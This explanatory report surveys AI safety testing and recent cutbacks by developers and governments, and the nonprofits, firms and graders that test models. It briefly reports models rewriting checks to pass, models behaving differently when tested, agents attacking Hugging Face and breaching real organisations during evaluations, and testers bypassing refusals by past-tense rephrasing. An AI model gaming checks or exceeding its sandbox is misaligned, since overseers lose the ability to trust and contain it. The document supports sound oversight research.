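# Independent safety testing of AI when developers or governments cut back their own

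## What is AI safety testing, and who normally does it?

AI safety testing means running structured tests on an AI model to learn whether it could cause serious harm, then using the results to decide what to fix, what to restrict and whether to release the model. The models discussed here are general-purpose ones, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer with limited supervision. A developer is a company that trains and releases such models. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and an evaluation is a single structured test.

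For now, the main way to learn what an AI model will do is to test it, because developers don't write its behaviour line by line. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well on huge quantities of data, and the developer finds out much of what it has learned only afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

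### What testers look for

Some evaluations measure capability, meaning what a model can do if someone wants it to, such as help a person with no laboratory training handle a dangerous virus. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, has a Virology Capabilities Test for questions like this. For two of its 2025 releases, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try biological scenarios they had devised themselves and score how much the model would help an expert like them compared with a novice, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The panel used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. The ordinary version would have refused some of the questions, and testers can't learn what a model knows from a refusal.

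Other evaluations measure propensity, or how a model tends to behave when nobody has told it to misbehave. A tester might give a model a broken program and see whether it repairs the program or quietly rewrites the check meant to catch the fault. Propensity can change even when capability hardly changes. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models' scores on standard tests hardly changed, but they became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice.

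Testers also check a model's safeguards, which are its training to refuse harmful requests, the filters around it, and the monitoring of its users. They usually do this by red-teaming, in which they play the attacker. The attacks can be very simple. A model that refuses a harmful request may comply when the tester rephrases it in the past tense, asking how people used to do it. Finding no faults does not show that the risk is low, because red teams with little time or access often miss them.

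### From training to release

A frontier model begins with pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". In post-training, the developer makes the base model useful, typically by alternating between training and testing until the results meet its specifications. It then adds the rest of the product, such as a chat interface, web access and content filters. The developer can deploy the model to its own staff (internal deployment), to customers (external deployment), or to one and then the other. After release, it continues to monitor and update the model.

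Most safety evaluations take place between post-training and external release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes the usual sequence. The developer's own staff first test whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Each developer's safety framework, a published policy, sets out which risks it tests for, the thresholds, and what it will do if a model crosses one. Many developers report the results at release in a system card. Outside testers tend to become involved late. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that they often get 10 to 14 days'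 notice before a public release.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing just before release suits frontier AI poorly. That timing is sensible for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer, but a powerful AI model can cause harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model, working as an agent on the company's systems, could pursue a goal nobody gave it. Testing just before public release is too late to prevent any of these. METR still regards pre-deployment testing as necessary, but it wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before a model goes into wide internal use. Outsiders know little about that period, and the models companies use internally can be more capable than anything on sale.

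Testing is also needed after release, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Who tests, and what each can decide

Four kinds of tester do this work. They differ most in whether they can get access to the model, decide what the public reads, and delay a release.

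The developer's staff can examine any version of the model at any stage, its managers choose what goes into the system card, and the company decides when to release. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but these remain largely voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for anyone else to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

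The best-known government testers are the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISSI, which was called AISI until June 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026. The American institute first gained access to models through agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, which let it test new models before and after release, and that November it published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the British institute, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. In February 2025 it authorised a private company, Scale AI, to test models on its behalf. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* presented this as a saving for governments, which would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities. Under that scheme, developers volunteered their models and could choose whether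 the institute saw the results. On those early terms, a government tester had expertise and standing but needed the developer's consent.

Outside evaluators are people or organisations that test a developer's models or practices and belong neither to the developer nor to a government. They include nonprofits such as METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research, as well as commercial firms and university researchers. They test unreleased models under contracts that set most of the terms. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts. Its evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, must keep the outputs of unreleased models confidential, and need OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay evaluators regardless of their results, and some decline the money. The developer also decides how long evaluators have to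 test a model. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model in 2026 and got four, NPR reports.

Contracts give evaluators very different levels of access, from typing questions into a model to reading its intermediate reasoning. None of the arrangements above lets the evaluator veto a release, but the evaluator can try to persuade the developer in private or, where the terms allow, inform the public. In September 2026, as companies began to talk of placing evaluators inside their offices, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calling for full editorial control and public disclosure of the terms of each evaluation. Their request suggests that evaluators did not routinely have these conditions already.

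Civil society groups usually test models after release. A consumer organisation or a children's charity can open ordinary accounts on a chatbot, pose as a fourteen-year-old, and record its replies. It needs no contract or approval to publish, and it tests the product as the public uses it, including any filters. However, it has only black-box access, meaning that it can only send inputs and read outputs. This kind of testing is more common than testing under contract with a developer. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessment relies on public information and publicly accessible products. They call it valuable but insufficient, because public information rarely shows the conditions under which a developer ran its own tests, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. They also recommend safe harbours, which are legal protections for good-faith testers. This suggests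 that testing a product without the company's permission carries some legal risk.

### Why a developer may test too little

So the party with the most power over testing also bears the expense and delay. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue that careful development takes money and time that a company may never recover. Their definition of careful development includes testing during development and a willingness to delay release. Delay hurts a company most when the first to market can lock in users and secure scarce researchers and hardware, because a competitor may launch while the company is still testing.

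There is a little behavioural evidence for this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to the opponent's previous move, so their choices did not depend only on their personal attitude to risk. The game was much simpler than a real company, which has lawyers and a board, but the result suggests that a developer's caution may depend on its place in the race. That would make developers that are behind the ones to watch.

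Test results can also hurt a developer's business. Under a typical safety framework, a result above the threshold commits the developer either to build and test safeguards or to wait. The safeguards may make the product worse, and reporting the result frankly may put customers off. A developer that never runs the test avoids these problems, at least until something goes wrong.

The third problem is that much of the benefit of safety goes to people who aren't the company's customers. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. A failure could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers, whose safety was not reflected in the cars' price. Economists call such harms negative externalities and expect companies to spend too little on preventing them.

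Even when customers pay for AI, the provider may not recover the full value of its safety work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. The provider invests in safety first and bargains over its fees afterwards. In an invented example, $6 million of safety work is worth $10 million to the customers, and bargaining splits that value evenly. The provider would recover $5 million and lose $1 million, so it does not do the work, even though the provider and its customers as a group would have been better off. Safety investment in Tsoy's model means extra training data, but the same reasoning applies to testing that leads to fixes.

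In the same model, however, business customers that compete with one another generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each loses ground if its own chatbot misbehaves. Companies have other reasons to test adequately, since unsafe products damage their reputations and invite lawsuits and regulation, and their staff may care about the consequences of what they build. Being first may also matter less than companies assume, because a latecomer can learn from the leader's mistakes. Askell and colleagues concede that a weak first-mover advantage means less pressure to cut corners. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, cautions that competition does not always reduce safety. Racing may stop making sense if the danger is bad enough and shared by all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites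 a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which high risk rules out perpetual racing and low risk sustains it, although hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

Most of these restraints depend on information. Customers can punish an unsafe model only if they can tell that it is unsafe, which is hard even for experts, and a victim can sue only if someone can trace the harm to a choice the developer made. So developers probably have decent reasons to test for failures that are frequent, visible and embarrassing to a paying customer. They have the least reason to test for harms that are rare, hard to trace and fall on strangers, such as help with a weapon, which are among the main harms that frontier safety testing exists to prevent. Nearly all of this is theory, which shows the direction of the incentive but little about its size, and Tsoy's model excludes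 catastrophic risks.

### Three kinds of cut

Developers have probably always tested less than the public would choose. The narrower gap that matters for outside testers opens when a developer or government tests less than it used to. This is different from the "evaluation gap" that researchers often mention, which is between a model's performance in tests and its performance in the world. Cuts to testing can take three forms.

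Less testing means that a developer runs fewer evaluations, gives them less time or fewer staff, or runs them later in the model's life. It can also mean that a government institute stops testing for some risk. Weaker promises mean that a developer commits to less, for example by rewriting its safety framework so that a dangerous result no longer obliges it to delay a release. Less publication means that the tests continue but outsiders learn less about them, because the system card is late or less detailed, or because the developer insists on redacting passages from an evaluator's report.

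A developer can cut back its testing, its reporting or its safety promises without cutting the others. It can drop a promise and go on testing as before, or keep every promise but stop explaining how it tested. Outsiders can find a dropped promise by comparing two versions of a published framework, and they can easily see when a system card is missing. A fall in testing is harder to notice because it happens inside the company, and harder still if the developer also publishes less. An outside evaluator with enough access can rerun a test that a developer has dropped, and can publish the result if its contract allows. It cannot replace a developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model, because only the developer can keep that promise.

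## What have developers and governments cut back?

In the best-known claim that a developer cut its safety testing, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time and resources it spent on checking new models for danger. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, which OpenAI was about to release, according to The Decoder's account of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The sources said OpenAI had cut testing because it wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Askell and colleagues had described this competitive pressure in 2019.

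The complaints also covered the kind of tests OpenAI ran. Testers can look for the worst a model could do by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset, and then testing the result. A determined attacker with access to the model might do the same. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse such as the development of biological weapons, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them in full only on older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's public safety report for o3-mini mentions how GPT-4o did on a biological task after fine-tuning but gives no such result for any newer model. Some testers had also worked on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model that the company goes on developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the version tested may differ from the one released.

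OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that automation had made its testing more efficient, and that no standard requires fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

This reply defends the shorter schedule and does not deny it, so the schedule probably did shrink. It is less clear how much testing OpenAI lost, because neither account gives the number of tests or staff hours for either model. A company can run thousands of automated questions overnight and reuse them on the next model, but a panel of virologists can't work much faster than it did in 2023, and neither can a red team looking for an attack that nobody has thought of. Short schedules did continue for outside testers. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra model more than a year after the Financial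 Times report.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its cut in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a model, and the new version dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

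Under the old rule, a pause depended on how dangerous the model was and how good the safeguards were, both of which Anthropic could examine itself. It now also depends on other companies' progress. Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the least careful companies then set the pace. That worry is reasonable, and a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure isn't worth much. But the new rule is weakest in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners. It also leaves Anthropic to judge whether it has a significant lead, and outsiders know little about how far ahead any company's unreleased models are.

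The same version added Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the safety work Anthropic plans, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers its models pose. Anthropic promised less but agreed to publish more, and neither change shows that it tested less. An outside evaluator may even find a detailed Risk Report more useful than a pledge because it contains checkable claims, although a report can't prevent a model's release.

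### What developers publish

Some system cards have come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published its model card (Google's name for a system card) about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Each company based its decision on a label it had chosen itself. This doesn't show that either company skipped its tests, but users couldn't read a full account of them, for those three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and permanently with GPT-4.1.

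The broadest measure of what developers publish is an annual Stanford University index that scores them on 100 indicators of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. Some developers' scores fell further, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, a secondary account.

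These figures are weaker evidence of a retreat than they look, because the two years are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and made several existing ones stricter, so a company that disclosed exactly the same information in both years could have lost points. It also scored 13 companies, four of them for the first time. The newcomers probably don't account for the whole fall. If the other nine had averaged 58, the newcomers would have needed to score about zero to bring the overall average down to 40. The stricter marking could account for a good deal more of the fall, but the published averages don't separate its effect from that of companies disclosing less.

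The index also covers much more than safety. OpenAI earned one point on the first 29 indicators in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for naming its web crawler and telling website owners how to block it. It got no points on its sources of training data, computing power, or energy and water use. Those are reasonable things to ask about, but a company could improve its score on them without running or reporting another safety test.

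*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies tend to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks but give limited information about their methods and the involvement of third parties. It also reports that outsiders have trouble reproducing the results. A reader may therefore learn that a model passed a test without learning how hard the test was. The five Frontier Model Forum members included in the index ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

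### The American centre's new mission

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. Its original task was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

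On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre became industry's main contact in the government. It was to agree voluntary tests with developers and focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to SSTI, which reports on innovation policy.

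This narrowed the centre's mission but left it with the dangers that frontier testers worry about most. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the centre kept testing models, although observers had expected a turn from safety to acceleration. The centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the order as a change of language rather than technology.

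Money is a more serious limit than the name. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found in November 2026 that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from earlier in the year, puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. It calculates that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Neither article says that the American budget used to be larger, so these figures show that the centre has little money but not that anyone cut its budget.

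Its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was running the centre as well as his own agency.

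### How the public reports stopped

The Wall Street Journal article, from June 2026, is the closest thing to a first-hand account of why the centre stopped publishing. Trump had signed an executive order on AI the week before. Administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, then told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for model evaluation to give more weight to security. Some officials saw the instruction as a bid by Cairncross and his allies to control testing. Some resented it because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

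The newspaper's sources for all of this are anonymous. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work, which neither confirms nor denies the instruction. Later reporting supports the main point, that the reports stopped. Transformer also dates the halt to June, and the Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking in August why it had happened. The reason for the halt is less certain, because security officials could sincerely want secrecy and also want control.

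The centre has still published some work, so the Associated Press statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. In July it published a joint test with the British institute, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers ran it in a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. In November the centre asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), its draft guidance for measuring how much an AI system helps a person carry out a task.

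The choice of Kimi K3 fits an older pattern. NIST's list of the centre's releases up to early June 2026 includes two joint pre-deployment tests with the British institute from 2024, around the time of the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The model evaluations it lists after the centre's change of name in 2025 are of systems from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in November 2025, covers an earlier Moonshot model. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, so most of its work had never reached the public. Reports devoted to American models had become rare well before the instruction to stop in June 2026, which removed the prospect that they would return.

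Secrecy can be reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into a network could help someone repeat the attack, and a developer may share more with a tester that keeps its findings private. But the British institute publishes results while withholding dangerous details, so Americans can learn more about an American model from it than from their own government. In December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The test had taken five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours without human help. The institute warned that its findings were a minimum estimate, and said that the network had no human defenders and that the usual safeguards were off.

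### Who the centre answers to

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information, says they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. A White House official said the move was needed because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre. If that is right, Cairncross already had some claim to a role in managing the centre when he told it to stop publishing.

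The Associated Press reported in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither side has yet produced an example of an altered finding.

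The White House has also been reluctant to explain its own testing plans. In September 2026, the administration agreed to release documents about its voluntary testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell what the government has taken over from the centre and what it has dropped.

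The centre remains one of the strongest technical teams in Washington, but nobody is obliged to take its results into account. Transformer reports that it tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government took the model offline. Its evaluation seems to have had little influence on that decision, which officials and business leaders close to the president fought over.

### The British institute's narrower remit

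Britain had already removed "safety" from the name of its testing body in February 2025, when the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers with a bearing on security, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a new team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

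The change was hardly a cut for people worried about catastrophic misuse, but it meant that the country's best-equipped public tester had shifted its focus away from problems such as chatbots treating job applicants differently by race. The announcement shows where the government wanted the institute to put its effort, but not how many bias tests the institute would otherwise have run.

The institute has stayed productive within its narrower field. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none from the American centre. The British testers may have found more, but the reports are an imperfect count of the American centre's work because developers choose what to include and the centre may share its findings privately.

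### Where testing grew

The evidence that governments test less is weak. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. These allowed testing before and after release, as did its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had since renegotiated. The centre then had agreements with five large developers. Developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed tests in classified settings.

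A task force to test AI for national security risks began in November 2024 with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it included more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

Later in May the White House had the centre take down its notice about the three agreements while officials finished the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported. Removing the notice did not in itself cancel the agreements, and two sources told Transformer that the centre was still testing frontier models. The public record therefore suggests that the American government tests more models than in 2024 but tells the public less about them. The centre's own figure of more than 40 evaluations isn't broken down by year or depth, so readers can't tell from it whether later tests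 were as thorough as the early ones.

Two other public bodies started their own tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. In November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of Congress, published the results of covert tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Its staff had posed as ordinary users that spring and asked for help planning a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. All four chatbots refused some requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the testers got round the safeguards each time and had a plan in under 12 hours, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Experts judged the plans workable. The office did not reveal which chatbot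 produced which plan, so customers cannot use the results to choose between the four.

Developers, too, invited more scrutiny after the summer of 2026. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack in August alongside OpenAI's own. In September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices or systems, and OpenAI promised the same. Leading companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes outside audits. These steps could add a kind of testing that hardly existed before, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can still limit what the evaluators see or stop using them.

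Anthropic made one cut in the same period for safety reasons. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, and in August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations. Testing a powerful hacking model can do damage if the model is not properly contained, so a fall in the number of tests is not always a sign of carelessness. An outside evaluator who wants to replace those tests will need containment at least as good as the developer's.

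### Which cuts are documented?

The evidence is thinnest for the amount of testing inside a company, where the main witnesses are anonymous.

| Change | Kind of cut | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter testing time, 2025 | Less testing | Alleged by eight unnamed people; OpenAI defended its speed. Effect on quality unknown |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2026 | Weaker promise | Documented in the company's own policy |
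| Late or missing system cards, 2025 | Less publication | Documented by release dates |
| Fall in Stanford's transparency scores, 2025 | Less publication | Documented as a low score; the size of the fall is uncertain because the indicators changed |
| British institute's remit, 2025 | Less testing of bias | Documented as a change of priorities; effect on the number of tests unknown |
| American centre's mission, 2025 | Weaker promise | Documented in the Commerce Department's announcement; testing continued |
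| American centre's reports, 2026 | Less publication | Halt well supported, though not total; reasons rest on unnamed officials |
| American centre's informal reporting to the White House, 2026 | None of the three, but a threat to independence | Alleged by two unnamed former officials; no known case of an altered finding |

Most of the documented cuts are to what developers and governments promise and publish about their testing. As far as outsiders can tell, many of the tests still happen, but the public can't see enough of them to judge their quality. Outside evaluators can't fill this gap in public information just by running more tests, because an evaluator who repeats a test under a contract that forbids publication gives a second opinion only to the developer.

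## Who has stepped in, and what have they taken on?

More than a dozen organisations outside the developers and governments now test AI models, grade the companies that make them, or write rules for testers. Most existed before the cuts, and few set out to replace work that others had dropped.

### Dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is probably the best known of the nonprofits. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a small group run by Paul Christiano that worked on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. In 2022 the center hired Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and set up a team to explore independent evaluations of the most advanced models, according to PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, which reproduces METR's announcements. In September 2023 the team published a description of Responsible Scaling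 Policies, the kind of safety framework that Anthropic rewrote in 2026, and explained why it found them promising. The team became a separate nonprofit that December, according to METR.

METR mostly tests what an AI agent can do without help, such as finishing a long programming task, breaking into a computer system, acquiring resources or speeding up AI research. It also looks for signs that a model is trying to undermine the test. Its 2026 risk assessment, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, considered whether AI agents could end up running in ways their developers never intended. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reports that METR has around 35 staff and that Barnes has found it harder to recruit researchers than to raise money.

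Other groups specialise. Apollo Research looks for deception, including whether a model pursues a goal covertly or behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Redwood Research works on limiting the damage if a model is already acting against its developer, and joined METR in investigating the Hugging Face attack. SecureBio covers biology. Transluce builds software that searches models for bad behaviour and helps people read the very long records AI agents leave.

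A late 2025 comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, illustrates how testers divide the work. OpenAI had six private testers for GPT-5. SecureBio handled biology, METR handled sabotage and the automation of AI research, Apollo handled covert behaviour, and Pattern Labs handled cyberattacks. Gray Swan and FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards. The British and American institutes and a Microsoft team also tested the model. Anthropic's testers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included Apollo and the British institute. Google and xAI said they had used outside testers but did not name them, and the Chinese developer Z.ai had worked with an academy that answers to a government ministry.

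The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Outside testers work by invitation, and the companies that invite the most of them tend to already do a fair amount of testing themselves, so outsiders can't be relied on to catch what careless developers miss. METR's assessment involving Meta in 2026 slightly reduced this gap in coverage.

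### Firms that sell testing

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, simulates attacks on computer networks and checks whether a model can find security flaws, exploit them and avoid detection. Goodfire sells interpretability, which means studying the calculations inside a model to find out what produces its behaviour. Faculty, a London consultancy, has worked for the British institute as well as for corporate and other public-sector clients. Accenture announced in January 2026 that it was buying Faculty.

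Scale AI is the clearest case of a private firm building a test for a government. In October 2026 it published DualChem, a benchmark (a standardised test for comparing models) with 600 chemistry questions. It was the first benchmark from the agreement Scale and the American centre had announced 20 months earlier.

Older benchmarks tend to use openly harmful requests. DualChem uses questions that a chemist could ask for a good or bad reason, such as how to synthesise a protein, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly. The best got about 67% right. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers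 had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

These are Scale's own figures, and they are better evidence of the models' judgement than of the danger. Scale wanted to learn how far a model could help a novice, but a correct answer doesn't show that a novice could carry out the procedure in a laboratory. Scale also keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. This makes high scores more believable, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good.

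The American centre chose chemistry, although Scale AI had suggested subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding when it announced the agreement in February 2025. The project seems to have followed the government's turn towards national security. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of government relations, told FedScoop that the government must interpret the results and make the policy decisions, and that Scale could build similar tests for any other subject. It may be able to, but the project has produced only one benchmark in 20 months. Scale is also less independent of the industry than a nonprofit would be, since Meta bought 49% of it in 2025.

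### Grading the companies

Two nonprofits grade developers on their safety practices, and neither relies mainly on its own tests of models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. To assess the safety of released models, the institute uses tests developed by others, including benchmarks from Stanford University and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

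SaferAI, a French nonprofit, began rating AI companies in October 2024, starting with six. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported that Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5 and xAI last with zero, mainly because xAI had published almost nothing about managing risk. SaferAI has since narrowed its method. In its latest assessment, its researchers scored only the text of twelve companies' safety frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment ("we will") earns more than a vague one ("we may consider"). The median score was 18%, and a company that copied its competitors' best provision on every point would still get only 54%.

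| Developer | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 (A+ = 4.3) | SaferAI, latest framework score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | No published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | No published framework |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No published framework |
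| Mistral | F (0.33) | No published framework |

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rate Meta and Google DeepMind differently because they measure different things. Google's framework uses more discretionary language, which lowers its score with SaferAI, while the institute also gives credit for research and for what companies publish elsewhere. Semafor reported that when Meta overtook Google in SaferAI's 2025 round, Google objected that the ratings left out some of its safety work. The objection is fair, but SaferAI's approach has an advantage for tracking cuts because it publishes its reasons for every score, so a reader can see which sentence in a framework changed and how that affected the rating. The institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential.

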